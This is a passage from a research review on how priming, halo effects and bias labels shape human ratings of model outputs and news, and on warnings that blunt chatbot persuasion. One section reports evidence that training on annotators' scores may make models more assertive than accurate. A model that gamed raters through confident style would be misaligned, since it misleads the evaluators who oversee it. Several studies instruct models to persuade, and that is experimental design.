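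Impressions that all annotators share cannot explain why the correlation was stronger in one group than in the other. If everyone liked a confident tone, for example, both c_j and s_j would be higher for confident responses, which would strengthen the correlation in both groups.

An older experiment suggests how strong personal impressions can be. In *RankME* (2018), crowdworkers rated the naturalness, informativeness and overall quality of sentences that three systems had generated from structured data, either all in one task or in separate tasks. On a six-point scale, naturalness and quality correlated at 0.54 in the joint task and −0.01 in the separate tasks.

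In the joint task, the workers barely agreed on either rating. The intra-class correlation, roughly the share of the variation due to differences between texts rather than raters, was 0.07 for naturalness and 0.02 for quality. With so little agreement, properties of the sentences could account for a correlation of at most about 0.1 between the two ratings. Most of the 0.54 correlation must have come from personal impressions that affected both.

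The separate tasks also hid the input data from workers who rated naturalness. The correlation between informativeness and quality moved in the opposite direction, rising from 0.00 in the joint task to 0.54 in the separate tasks. Asking the same people for both ratings therefore does not always produce a stronger correlation, because the format of the task can change what people mean by "quality". In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, the shared-rater effect could explain anywhere from very little to all of the difference between the groups, and we cannot determine how much from the published correlations.

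### A comparison that could settle the question

Separating the two explanations requires error marks from people who gave neither set of scores. The existing data would allow this. A researcher could take the error marks that two of the four error-checkers gave each response, and correlate them with the average score from the other two error-checkers and with the average score from two score-only annotators. Both correlations would then compare two people's error marks with two other people's scores.

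Without priming, the two correlations should be about equal (both 0.25 in the numerical example). If the error marks still predicted the other error-checkers' scores better, the shared-rater effect could not explain the difference, and priming would be a much more likely cause. The researcher could repeat the calculation for all six ways of choosing two of the four error-checkers, to avoid depending on one arbitrary split.

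Each response appeared in four pairs and one person could annotate up to 200 times, so the same annotator may have judged a response more than once. The analysis would have to exclude those cases. Subtracting each annotator's average from their scores would be simpler, but it would only remove general strictness or leniency, not the effect of one person noticing a particular mistake.

A positive result would still not show how the checklist worked. Error-checkers might have given the listed errors more weight, or found more errors because they were instructed to look up facts. Differences between the people who chose each task could also have contributed to the result.

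The individual ratings from both groups are public in *human-feedback-paper*, the repository that accompanies Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo's paper. The files from the first experiment also contain six ratings that the researchers never used, for detail, clarity, creativity, usefulness, style and confidence. If the error-checkers gave these ratings before the overall score, they had already considered other qualities besides the ten errors. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published the split comparison or any other re-analysis of the priming result.

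### Responses to the wrong prompt

A quality check in the first experiment provides better evidence that general impressions affected the error marks. The researchers included some pairs in which both responses came from the same model, but one answered a different prompt. For example, an annotator might see a request for a product description next to a good summary of an unrelated news article. Annotators rated the mismatched response lower more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention.

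Error-checkers also marked mismatched responses as less relevant and less consistent with the request, as they should have. Their marks for repetition, refusal and formatting did not get worse. But they reported more factual errors and self-contradictions, even though changing the prompt does not change whether a statement is true and the instructions told them to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request.

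Hosking and colleagues suggest that annotators form a first impression of a response, which then influences how they judge its separate aspects. This halo effect runs in the opposite direction to criteria priming, because a low opinion of the response would lead annotators to mark errors. It would also strengthen the correlation between the error-checkers' marks and their scores, because both would reflect the same person's impression.

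The halo did not affect three of the error types. It may spread mainly to aspects that are hard to check. Annotators can see whether a response repeats itself, but they have to guess whether a claim is true if they don't look it up. Some annotators may also have taken "factually incorrect" to mean that the response was a wrong answer to the prompt.

The check has an advantage over most evidence of halo effects, because the researchers knew in advance which ratings should stay the same. Correlations between criteria are otherwise ambiguous, since good writers often do well on everything. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, reports raw correlations of 0.54 to 0.74 between trained human raters' scores for different traits. After adjustment for essay quality, the human raters' remaining halo was 0.00 to 0.26 when the statistical model included only human raters, and 0.36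 to 0.59 when it also included AI judges.

### Confident mistakes

The follow-up experiment tested whether the style of a response affects how many errors people find in it. The researchers gave the models hidden instructions to sound cautious and uncertain, to sound authoritative and persuasive, to use simple language, or to use complex language. Some responses had no style instruction. One group of annotators gave overall scores, a second checked for seven types of error before giving scores, and a third rated how assertive and complex each response was.

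Confident responses might really contain fewer errors, so the researchers carefully checked 300 of the responses themselves and treated these "expert" judgements as an estimate of the true error rates. The percentages of responses with errors were as follows.

| Style | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, experts | Inconsistencies, crowdworkers | Inconsistencies, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
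| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| No instruction | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |

The crowdworkers found the most factual errors in cautious responses and the fewest in assertive ones, the reverse of what the experts found. They found errors at more than half the experts' rate in cautious responses, but at less than a tenth of the experts' rate in assertive ones. Cautious responses tended to be shorter and made fewer claims, which may be why they contained fewer errors.

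Complex language had no comparable effect on factual errors. Crowdworkers reported them in 5.1% of the simple responses and 4.4% of the complex ones, while experts reported them in 25.0% and 18.6%, respectively.

The experts' rates come from only about 60 responses per style, and the experts were the researchers, who knew what the study was about. These rates may be too high or too low by several points, but an error of that size would hardly explain a tenfold gap. The cautious style also raised the models' refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. The researchers left refusals out of the main comparison, but including them led to much the same conclusions.

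These results also help explain why the average scores barely moved. The crowdworkers missed most of the factual errors despite instructions to look facts up, so they had no reason to lower their scores.

Annotators can also report too many errors. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), annotators marked the exact words that were wrong in short highlights of longer descriptions. Only 24% of them passed the attention checks, and when internal experts reviewed a sample of the marks, slightly over half contained no error. Asking people to mark mistakes may encourage them to find some. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) is closer to Hosking and colleagues' result, reporting that fluent language and citations can hide factual errors from human evaluators.

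Responses rated as more assertive also got higher overall quality scores (a correlation of 0.68), as did responses rated as more complex (0.53). Different people rated style and quality, so the shared-rater effect cannot explain these correlations. It is less clear whether assertiveness raises quality scores, because good responses may strike people as more assertive.

If annotators reward assertiveness, training on their scores could make models more assertive than accurate. Hosking and colleagues offer early evidence of this. Llama 2 13B was more assertive than Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. Meta trained Llama 2 with RLHF, while Cohere trained Command on preference scores by a different method. But the two models differed in many other ways, and all three researchers had worked at Cohere.

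### Later studies with the same problem

No study appears to have repeated the two-group experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. Newer work has collected both overall and criterion ratings, but usually from the same people. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) studied when AI judges agree with humans. They used a dataset in which three experts scored each of 250 model outputs from 1 to 5 and also answered yes-or-no questions about whether it followed each part of the instruction. The dataset could not show whether the questions changed the experts' overall scores, because it has no scores from people who never saw the questions.

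Researchers have started to test how asking AI judges for several judgements at once affects their answers, which is easier to test with models than with people. *Multi-Crit* (2025) compared judging one criterion at a time with judging all of them in a single pass. In a single pass, the judges were more likely to prefer the same response on every criterion, even though the prompt told them to treat each one separately. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate judgements in its main tests for this reason, citing research on halo effects in human ratings.

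Judging each criterion separately does not always improve accuracy, however. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, asking about each criterion separately lowered the judges' average accuracy score by 3.0 points when they also had to explain their verdicts, and by 0.2 points when they did not. The human annotators in that benchmark had rated overall quality together with the other four criteria. If their rating on one criterion influenced their ratings on others, a judge with the same tendency might match them better without being more accurate. But the drop of only 0.2 points without explanations gives that idea little support.

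The priming result might not hold for current models. Refusals of reasonable requests had the largest influence on scores in 2023, and they are easy to notice with or without a checklist. When a response contains only subtle errors, a checklist could matter more because it prompts annotators to look for them, or less because they look and find nothing.

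## Experiments that label news articles as biased or unbiased

Researchers have tested bias labels on news articles written by people, often to learn whether browser extensions and news sites that display political leanings change how people read. These experiments come closest to the missing test on model outputs because different groups read the same text with different labels. However, they measured perceived bias, credibility or trust, and none reports an overall quality score.

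Labels that placed an article on a left–right scale had little consistent effect. General warnings and marked passages led readers to rate slanted articles as more biased, but this could be because readers became better at noticing bias or because they became more suspicious of everything.

### Left, right and centre labels on neutral articles

*Political bias indicators and perceptions of news* (Bruchmann, Vincent and Folks, 2023) reports two experiments with American crowdworkers. In the first, 394 people each read one of three articles on subjects without a current partisan angle: whether Abraham Lincoln's assassin escaped, seaweed on Florida's beaches, and slow home sales. NoBias, a browser extension that estimates political slant from an article's wording, rated all three as centre-leaning. The researchers reformatted the articles to look like they came from a small regional newspaper,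 so that opinions about famous outlets would not affect the ratings.

Participants were randomly assigned to see a label saying that the article was left-leaning, right-leaning or centrist, or to see no label. The label appeared at the top, middle and bottom of the page. Participants then rated the article's bias, its credibility and its source's credibility from 1 to 7. The analysis covered 193 liberals and 159 conservatives and excluded 42 people who leaned neither way.

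| Label | Perceived bias, liberals | Perceived bias, conservatives | Credibility, liberals | Credibility, conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.66 | 2.33 | 5.24 | 4.94 |
| Centre | 2.54 | 3.20 | 5.16 | 5.22 |
| Left | 2.98 | 3.51 | 4.75 | 5.06 |
| Right | 2.70 | 3.50 | 4.64 | 5.36 |

Bruchmann and colleagues found no effect of the labels on perceived bias, reporting an F statistic below 1. F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and is around 1 when only chance is involved. The null result is less secure than it looks, because if the groups were about equal in size, the published means and standard deviations would give an F of about 2.4, just short of the 2.6 needed for statistical significance.

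Most of the variation comes from conservatives, who saw more bias in articles with any label, even "centre", than in those without one. Perhaps any mention of bias led them to look for it. But this difference is only one of many comparisons in a small sample, and liberals did not show the same pattern.

The labels' effect on credibility depended on the reader's politics. Liberals found the articles less credible with a right label than with no label (4.64 against 5.24, p = .026), while conservatives' ratings did not differ reliably. The researchers interpret this as distrust of the other side. But liberals' ratings were almost as low with a left label, so they may have distrusted any article labeled as slanted. The evidence that liberals and conservatives responded differently is also weak. The F (4.09) and p (.042) reported for that test do not match, and the reported effect size fits the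 weaker result.

Two features of the design make the comparison with unlabelled articles harder to interpret. Every label also described the source as "very credible", which could have hidden a loss of credibility. Participants also read in the instructions that the study was about how bias indicators influence perceptions of news, so they could easily guess its purpose. Guessing the purpose would normally exaggerate the influence of the labels (a demand effect), yet the ratings hardly changed.

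Participants agreed with NoBias in rating the centre label as more accurate (5.12) than the left (4.35) or right (4.29) label, so they did not simply believe the labels.

### True and false labels on slanted articles

Because the neutral articles gave readers little reason to believe an accusation of bias, Bruchmann and colleagues chose a left-leaning and a right-leaning article on each of three partisan topics for their second experiment: a gun activist's visit to a university, a court case about businesses that refuse to serve same-sex couples, and an abortion bill. They recruited 616 people and analysed 533, again leaving out those who leaned neither left nor right. Participants saw a label with the article's true leaning according to NoBias, a false centre label, or no label.

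The labels again had no reliable effect on how much bias people saw. Across the published groups, the average bias rating was 4.32 with the true label, 4.20 with the centre label and 4.26 without a label. With roughly 180 people per label, the 95% interval for the difference between the true label and no label runs from about −0.3 to 0.5, so a modest effect is still possible. All these averages are well above those for the neutral articles, which suggests that readers noticed much of the slant without needing a label.

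Credibility ratings differed more. The averages for the right-leaning articles below give equal weight to liberals and conservatives.

| Article | True label | False centre label | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 4.86 | 5.19 | 4.84 |
| Right-leaning | 5.27 | 4.89 | 5.02 |

Participants rated left-leaning articles as more credible when they were falsely labelled as centre than when they were correctly labelled as left-leaning (p = .046) or had no label (p = .029). Credibility was almost the same with the correct label as with no label, so the difference came from the centre label raising credibility. Without the no-label condition, a researcher would have found the same 0.33-point gap between the two labels and might have concluded that labelling an article as biased lowers its credibility.

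The centre label did not help the right-leaning articles, whose ratings fell, though not reliably (p = .189). There is no obvious reason why a reassuring label would help only left-leaning articles. That apparent benefit may be due to chance, since Bruchmann and colleagues describe both experiments as exploratory and a test across all three labels on the left-leaning articles narrowly missed significance (p = .052).

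In an experiment described in PsyPost's *A newsroom's political makeup affects public trust, study finds*, people trusted a newsroom with a politically balanced staff about as much as one whose politics they knew nothing about. Both Democrats and Republicans trusted a newsroom much less when the other side dominated it.

The labels did affect which way readers thought the articles leaned. On a scale from 1 (very conservatively biased) to 7 (very liberally biased), conservatives gave the unlabelled articles an average of 4.91 and liberals gave them 4.05. With either kind of label, the two groups' averages were about 0.1 apart. The labels may have given both groups a common reference point, but readers did not agree more closely with NoBias. Readers of the left-leaning articles rated the false centre label as more accurate than the true one (5.22 against 4.56).

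That last result raises doubts about the labels the study treated as true. The researchers relied on NoBias to choose them and did not check beforehand whether people saw the same slant. They also warn that crowdworkers may not have paid close attention, which would weaken any label's effect.

### A warning, marked passages or a place on a scale

"Biased" labels can give readers quite different information. An experiment in *How do we raise media bias awareness effectively?* (Spinde, Jeggle and colleagues, 2022) compared three kinds. Each of 985 Americans read a slanted article about abortion or gun laws from a liberal or a conservative outlet. The researchers randomized each kind of label separately, so some participants saw all three and others saw none.

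The general warning came before the article and began, "Beware of biased news coverage. Read consciously. Don't be fooled." It explained media bias with an example but contained no claim about the article itself. The marked passages were highlighted in the text, and a short explanation of each problem appeared when the reader moved the cursor over the highlight. The political classification was a bar below the article that showed the source's position between left and right.

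Participants then rated the article on fairness, partiality, acceptability, trustworthiness and persuasiveness, and the researchers averaged the five answers into one measure of perceived bias. The effect sizes in the table are approximate conversions from the published F statistics.

| Aid | When readers saw it | F | Increase in perceived bias (standard deviations) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | Before the article | 8.29 | 0.18 | .004 |
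| Marked passages | During the article | 24.00 | 0.31 | < .001 |
| Political classification | After the article | 2.56 | 0.10 | .110 |

The marked passages probably worked best because they gave readers evidence. A reader who doubts that an article is biased can look at a highlighted phrase and decide whether it is loaded. With the warning, readers had a reason to be careful but had to find the bias themselves.

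A left-leaning outlet can publish a fair report, so an article's position on a left–right scale doesn't show whether anything is wrong with it. Participants who saw the classification placed the liberal and conservative articles further apart politically (p = .003), so they did take it in. They apparently treated it as information about the source's politics rather than as a criticism. The small effect also fits Bruchmann and colleagues' results, since their labels gave much the same information.

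The p-values make the contrast between the warning and the classification look stronger than it is. Each effect is uncertain by about 0.12 standard deviations in either direction, so the difference between 0.18 and 0.10 could easily be chance. There is stronger evidence that marked passages work better than the classification. However, the three aids appeared at different times, and a bar at the end of an article cannot affect how someone reads the text before it.

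A note reading "This text is biased" criticises a particular text, as the highlights do, but offers no evidence. Its effect therefore can't be inferred from any of the three results.

The reader's politics affected ratings more than any of the aids did. People saw more bias in articles from the other political side, and this difference explained about 11% of the remaining variation in ratings, compared with 2.5% for the marked passages. The general warning did not reliably change this political gap (p = .218), although research on persuasion suggests that warnings should have more effect when a message contradicts the reader's views.

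Labels about political leaning can even make news seem more accurate. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) ran an experiment with 1,000 people and showed some of them left, centre or right labels from the news aggregator Ground News next to political headlines. On average, participants rated these headlines as more accurate than headlines without labels. They may have taken the label as a sign that someone had checked the source. They gave the labels less weight when the headline conflicted with their politics, and the labels lowered accuracy ratings among highly educated people and frequent users of social media.

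Another group saw ChatGPT's verdict on each headline, ranging from "accurate" to "inaccurate", and their ratings closely followed the verdicts. But ChatGPT gave different verdicts to different headlines, so some of that pattern could reflect differences between the headlines that people would have noticed without the verdicts. Assigning verdicts at random would have separated the effect of the verdicts from the effect of those differences.

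### Better detection or more suspicion

All the articles in Spinde, Jeggle and colleagues' experiment were slanted, so the researchers couldn't test whether readers saw bias where there was none. They acknowledge not knowing whether the warning or the highlights would help people recognise a fairly balanced article. When they tested each item separately, the warning had no reliable effect on ratings of partiality, the item closest to bias itself. Suspicion and a general loss of goodwill could explain that result better than improved detection of bias, although tests of single items are less sensitive.

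Researchers need both biased and neutral material to separate readers' ability to detect bias from their general suspicion. For example, they could ask three readers to each mark the biased sentences in a set of 100, half of them biased and half neutral.

| Reader | Biased sentences marked | Neutral sentences marked | F1 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 25 | 10 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| More suspicious | 35 | 19 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
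| Better at detection | 35 | 10 | 0.74 | 1.37 |

F1 is a common accuracy score, calculated as

F1 = 2 × biased sentences marked / (all sentences marked + all biased sentences).

The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") comes from the study of perception:

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of biased sentences marked, F is the share of neutral sentences marked, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. The suspicious reader marks more of everything, which raises F1 but leaves d′ almost unchanged. Only the reader who can better tell the sentences apart has a clearly higher d′.

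In *Enhancing Media Literacy*, Spinde, Wu and colleagues (2024) used F1 to test whether people learn from bias highlights. In their first experiment, 470 people rated 23 sentences with highlights based on expert judgements, highlights from an AI model, or no highlights. They then rated 23 new sentences without highlights. The researchers report that the expert highlights improved accuracy by 0.42 standard deviations and the AI highlights by 0.23, but these figures include the first set of sentences, on which participants could score well by copying the expert highlights.

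On the new sentences, people who had seen expert markings scored 0.25 standard deviations higher than the control group (p = .023), and those who had seen AI markings scored 0.21 higher (p = .077). About half of the sentences were biased, so a participant who called every sentence biased would have scored an F1 of 0.67. The improvement could therefore come from better detection, a greater tendency to call sentences biased, or both.

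The AI markings were much less accurate than the expert ones. In the published version of the study, Spinde, Wu and colleagues report that the model missed 5 biased sentences and wrongly flagged 8 neutral ones, apparently out of 46 in total. Yet people who had seen the AI markings did almost as well on the new sentences as people who had seen the expert markings. If readers had learned mainly from the content of the markings, the errors should have hurt their performance more. Some of the benefit may have come from paying attention to bias, especially as the control group also improved with practice. Every participant also had to respond to the statement "In my opinion, this sentence is biased", which the researchers acknowledge may have led people to expect bias.

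In a second experiment, 846 people practised on articles with different combinations of markings and then marked the bias in an unmarked article about the James Webb telescope. Those who had practised with marked phrases had F1 scores about 0.46 standard deviations higher. Markings that showed which phrases were typical of the left or the right lowered the scores slightly, by about 0.14 standard deviations. But while these political markings were visible, they had helped people pick the more biased of two articles (70.8% were correct, compared with 62.7% without them). Political leaning may help people compare whole articles but distract them when they look for loaded words. Participants missed many biased sentences, so marking more sentences would tend to raise F1 in this experiment too.

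Hinterreiter, Bahß and colleagues (2026) measured d′ as well as F1 in *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias*. They randomly assigned 214 people to one of six indicators or none. Participants first read nine short statements about Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, with any indicator they had been assigned, then clicked on the biased words in six statements about abortion without indicators. They also rated how biased each statement was. The last column shows how much each group's ratings differed from those of the group without an indicator, after adjustment for politics and other factors.

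| Indicator | F1 | d′ | Change in perceived bias (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.96 | – |
| Highlighted words | 0.51 | 1.28 | +0.19 |
| Gauge marked low, medium and high | 0.53 | 1.20 | 0.00 |
| Plain bar | 0.43 | 0.94 | −0.25 |
| Political scale | 0.45 | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Sentiment scale | 0.47 | 1.08 | 0.00 |
| Trust score | 0.49 | 1.17 | −0.05 |

The evidence of improved detection was clearest for the highlights. People who had seen them found 37% of the biased words, compared with 25% in the control group, and more of the words they marked were correct (82% compared with 77%). Their adjusted d′ was 0.25 higher (95% interval 0.05 to 0.46). They also gave higher bias ratings, so readers can become more accurate while also seeing more bias.

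The gauge raised F1, but its effect on d′ was not reliable. People who had seen it found more biased words, but the share of their marks that were correct barely changed. Hinterreiter and colleagues suggest that people learned from the gauge how much to mark rather than what to look for.

The plain bar showed the same percentage of biased words as the gauge but without the categories, and it lowered perceived bias. Readers may have thought that a bar filled to 30% or 50% meant "not very biased", although the researchers counted anything above 30% as high. An evaluator who shows annotators a bias score without explaining the scale could therefore make a slanted text look less biased.

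These findings are tentative because each group had only about 30 people, and the result for highlights would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for testing six indicators. The answer key was also uncertain, since the three researchers who marked the biased words agreed only moderately before they discussed their differences (0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Still, the best available evidence that readers can become more accurate comes from showing them the biased words. None of these experiments shows that a bare statement about bias has the same benefit.

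### When readers make the accusation themselves

Deciding that an article is biased can also influence a reader's later ratings of it. In *(Mis)perception of bias in print media*, Litovsky (2021) asked 102 people to read a *New York Times* report about a knife attack in Israel. One group answered five questions about the article's overall bias, then eight about possible problems in parts such as its language, facts, headline and photograph. The other group answered the eight questions first. Higher scores on the scale from 0 to 10 meant more bias.

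| Questions | Mean when asked first | Mean when asked second | p for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of the article | 3.13 | 3.90 | .017 |
| Overall bias | 4.65 | 4.05 | Not significant |

People who had already judged the article as a whole rated its parts as more biased, by 0.77 points (t(100) = 2.44). A halo effect would produce this result, which resembles Hosking and colleagues' finding that annotators reported more factual errors in responses to the wrong prompt. Commitment could also explain it, because someone who has just called an article biased may feel obliged to find examples. Taken individually, only the ratings of the headline and the photograph rose reliably, although the other six also rose.

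Judging the parts first lowered the later rating of overall bias by 0.60 points, but this difference was not reliable. Litovsky reports the mean for overall bias asked first as both 4.56 and 4.65, so the drop may be only 0.51. Either figure is close enough to 0.77 that the study cannot show that the influence runs only one way. With about 50 people in each group, it could easily have missed an effect of the parts on the whole.

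Litovsky also found that people reported less bias when they began with questions about the article's parts (3.13) than when they began with questions about the whole (4.56, t(100) = 3.9, p < .001). She suggests that careful reading protects against false accusations of bias. But participants could look back at the article only during the questions about its parts, and the two sets of questions asked about different things, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of careful reading.

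The experiment used a single article, which Litovsky judged to be objective. If the article was slanted, higher ratings could have been more accurate. Few participants held strong views on the conflict, so the results may not apply to committed partisans. For model outputs, the study suggests that asking "Is this response biased?" before asking for criterion ratings may be risky, even when the response has no label.

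### Bias, credibility and quality

Perceived bias and credibility are often correlated, but they are different judgements. In Hinterreiter and colleagues' data, statements that people saw as more biased also tended to seem less trustworthy (a correlation of −0.61). The same people gave both ratings, so their personal impressions probably explain part of this correlation. Perceived bias correlated even more strongly with how emotional a statement seemed (0.71), which suggests that readers have trouble telling slanted text from emotional text.

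A label can also affect trust without affecting perceived bias. The group that saw a trust score reported the lowest average trust, 3.80 out of 7, compared with 4.37 in the group that saw a political scale. It did not see the statements as more biased than the control group did. Hinterreiter and colleagues suspect that the trust score made people sceptical in general, but they do not report a direct test of the difference in trust.

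*Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) collected ratings of trustworthiness and completeness before asking about political slant in a separate final round. Litovsky's results support this order, since asking about overall bias could influence later ratings. Spinde, Jeggle and colleagues combined fairness, trustworthiness and persuasiveness in one score, so their average cannot show whether readers thought an article was slanted, unreliable or merely unconvincing.

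Labels that change how people rate articles may not change their behaviour. CSMaP's *Does Presenting Credibility Labels of Journalistic Sources Affect News Consumption?* reports a test of NewsGuard, a browser extension that rates the credibility of news sites. NewsGuard's ratings had no discernible effect on the average user's false beliefs or choice of news.

Overall quality is a broader judgement than bias or credibility. A label that lowered only the perceived balance of a text might barely change its overall score, unless a halo effect also lowered ratings of clarity or usefulness. Bruchmann and colleagues asked participants how interesting they found the article, which is the closest measure to a quality rating in these experiments, but they did not publish the answers.

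## Experiments that tell people a language model is biased

Some warnings about language models clearly change how people respond to them, whereas left–right labels on news articles had little consistent effect. In the main experiments, people read a warning and then discussed a political or economic question with a chatbot. Warnings that the chatbot favoured the other party, or that it might manipulate its users, made it less persuasive. A mild general statement about bias made almost no difference. The experiments mainly measured changes in people's opinions, and none collected an overall quality score.

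### A warning that the model favours the other party

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found the 0.31 drop in rated persuasiveness in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. For their experiment, in December 2025 and January 2026, they recruited Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that mainstream academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. The final sample had 2,144 people.

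Each participant had a three-round conversation about one of these beliefs with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that participants knew as ChatGPT. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without inventing evidence. Before the conversation, they randomly assigned each participant to one of four screens:

- The control screen contained no information about bias.
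- The general warning acknowledged that no AI system is perfectly neutral.
- The light partisan warning stated that the model's training data leaned towards the other party's side. Republicans read about a left-wing skew and Democrats about a right-wing skew.
- The strong partisan warning repeated this claim and added facts that linked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to the other party. It included a photograph of him with Donald Trump or the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi.

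Participants rated their agreement with the mistaken belief from 0 to 4 before and after the conversation. The researchers scored anyone who switched to the economists' position as 0. The figures below for the general warning are approximate conversions from the regression results in the preprint, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*.

| Screen | Average fall in agreement | Reduction in persuasion (95% interval) |
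|---|---|---|
| No warning | 1.20 | – |
| General warning | 1.17 | 2% (−12% to 17%) |
| Light partisan warning | 0.93 | 23% (9% to 35%) |
| Strong partisan warning | 0.86 | 28% (16% to 40%) |

Even after the strong warning, the model was almost three-quarters as persuasive as it was without one. The warning had a larger effect on complete changes of mind. Among people who had held the belief strongly, 34.4% of the control group gave it up entirely, compared with 22.1% of those who read the strong warning.

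Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion reliably more than the general warning did. The difference between the light and strong partisan warnings could easily be due to chance, so there is little evidence that the details about Altman mattered.

DiGiuseppe and Robison checked whether the warnings had registered by asking participants after the conversation whether ChatGPT had a political bias. Without a warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think it was biased against their party. The partisan warnings made members of both parties more likely to think so, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Between 76% and 80% of participants correctly recalled which bias, if any, the researchers had mentioned.

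The effect should be strongest among committed partisans if motivated reasoning explains it. The researchers found no reliable difference in the effect by strength of partisanship, dislike of the other party, trust in AI or knowledge of the topic. But the subgroups were small, and the model contradicted every participant, so the experiment could not compare people who agreed with the model and people who disagreed.

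No participants were told that the model was biased in favour of their own party, either. Unlike the general warning, the partisan warnings said which way the model was biased, and it was always against the reader's party. The experiment cannot show which of these two differences mattered.

### Ratings and behaviour after the warning

The question closest to a quality rating was "How persuasive did you find the arguments the LLM presented?" The strong warning lowered these ratings by 0.31 standard deviations, while its effect on beliefs was 0.22 standard deviations (95% interval 0.11 to 0.33). The difference may be due to chance, but the ratings appear to have moved at least as much as the beliefs.

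Participants answered this question immediately after restating their belief. Someone who had just reported no change of mind had a reason to call the arguments unpersuasive, whatever their quality. A demand effect could also have lowered the ratings, since most participants remembered the warning. The strong warning reduced trust in AI chatbots by 0.10 standard deviations and willingness to use ChatGPT again to challenge one's opinions by 0.20.

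The transcripts provide evidence that does not depend on participants' own reports. DiGiuseppe and Robison had another model, GPT-5-mini, read pairs of conversations and choose the one in which the human argued more. Each of the 2,010 usable transcripts appeared in about 60 comparisons. They used a Bradley–Terry model to turn the choices into scores, and measured dismissiveness the same way.

People who had read the strong warning wrote more and argued more. There was little evidence that they dismissed the model's arguments or lost interest, although the method measured dismissiveness less reliably. The increase in arguing fits the older finding that warnings lead people to think of counter-arguments. However, people who remain unconvinced for other reasons also tend to argue, so the arguing may result from their resistance rather than cause it.

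### A general warning about manipulation

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) found that a general warning can have a substantial effect. In two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans, some participants read that language models can have motives besides accuracy, can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. The warning was accurate, since the researchers had instructed the models to change participants' minds.

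In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. The researchers combined answers to four attitude questions and a choice between two charities into a score from 0 to 100. Participants who had read the warning were 1.81 points less persuaded than those who had not (95% interval 0.74 to 2.89).

In the second experiment, 1,216 people each talked with Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage. The general warning reduced attitude change by 3.23 points, but this narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .053). Another group read the same warning plus a sentence saying which side the model would argue for. Their attitude change was 3.50 points smaller than without a warning (p = .046), so knowing the model's side made no detectable difference beyond the general warning.

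A larger share of people dropped out after the version that revealed the model's side (11.6%) than in the control group (7.9%). Leaving that version out of the analysis barely changed the overall result.

Pooling both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1% (95% interval 36.8% to 59.5%), and that the general warning alone reduced it by 45.9%. They calculated the percentage reduction for each topic or style of argument, then averaged them.

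The results in points suggest a smaller reduction, of about a quarter. The warning reduced persuasion by an average of 2.06 points, while attitudes in the control groups moved by an average of 8.42 points. This comparison is rough because the two averages weight the experiments differently and the control figure is very uncertain (0.50 to 16.34). There is good evidence that the warning reduced persuasion, but weaker evidence that it cut persuasion in half.

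Some of the change in the control groups may have happened without persuasion, because people who give an extreme answer often give a more moderate one when asked again. The models usually argued against a participant's initial position, so this drift would look like persuasion. If the control figure includes it, the warning removed a larger share of the actual persuasion than the percentages suggest.

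Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI. Trust dropped by 0.83 points on a 100-point scale, with a 95% interval from a drop of 2.35 to a rise of 0.69. This result differs only slightly from the small loss of trust in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment. If trust ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, that loss would be about 2.5 points on the 100-point scale, just outside the interval.

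### Why one general warning worked and the other did not

The two general warnings gave readers very different impressions. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants read that models learn from "diverse datasets", that developers design them to be balanced, and that companies work to reduce bias. The only advice was to treat the answers as helpful tools and not as the final word on contested issues. Some readers may have found this warning reassuring.

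Orchinik and Rand's participants read about motives, manipulation and a specific tactic to watch for, which was emphasising one side of an issue. A plausible explanation is that people resist a model when they have reason to think it is working against them, and that the word "bias" alone does not give them that reason. The partisan warnings would have worked for the same reason. This is conjecture, because neither team compared the two general warnings directly.

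The topics may also have mattered. DiGiuseppe and Robison's model could cite a consensus among economists, whereas Orchinik and Rand chose contested political issues with reasonable arguments on both sides. Suspicion may reduce persuasion less when the evidence is strong, and Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs. But the partisan warnings did reduce persuasion on the economic topics. The choice of model is a less likely explanation, because both teams found effects with GPT-4.1.

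Part of the contrast may also come from expressing the results as percentages. Without a warning, GPT-4.1 moved DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants by 30% of the scale, far more than the 8.42 points out of 100 in the other experiments. On a scale converted to 100 points, their general warning reduced this shift by 0.7 points, with a 95% interval from an increase of 3.7 to a reduction of 5.0. That range includes both of Orchinik and Rand's estimates for their general warning. The general warnings could therefore have had similar effects in points, although the scales are not equivalent.

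*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about social issues while an AI system suggested biased ways to complete their sentences. Their attitudes moved towards the system's position, and warning them about the bias before or after the task did not reduce the effect.

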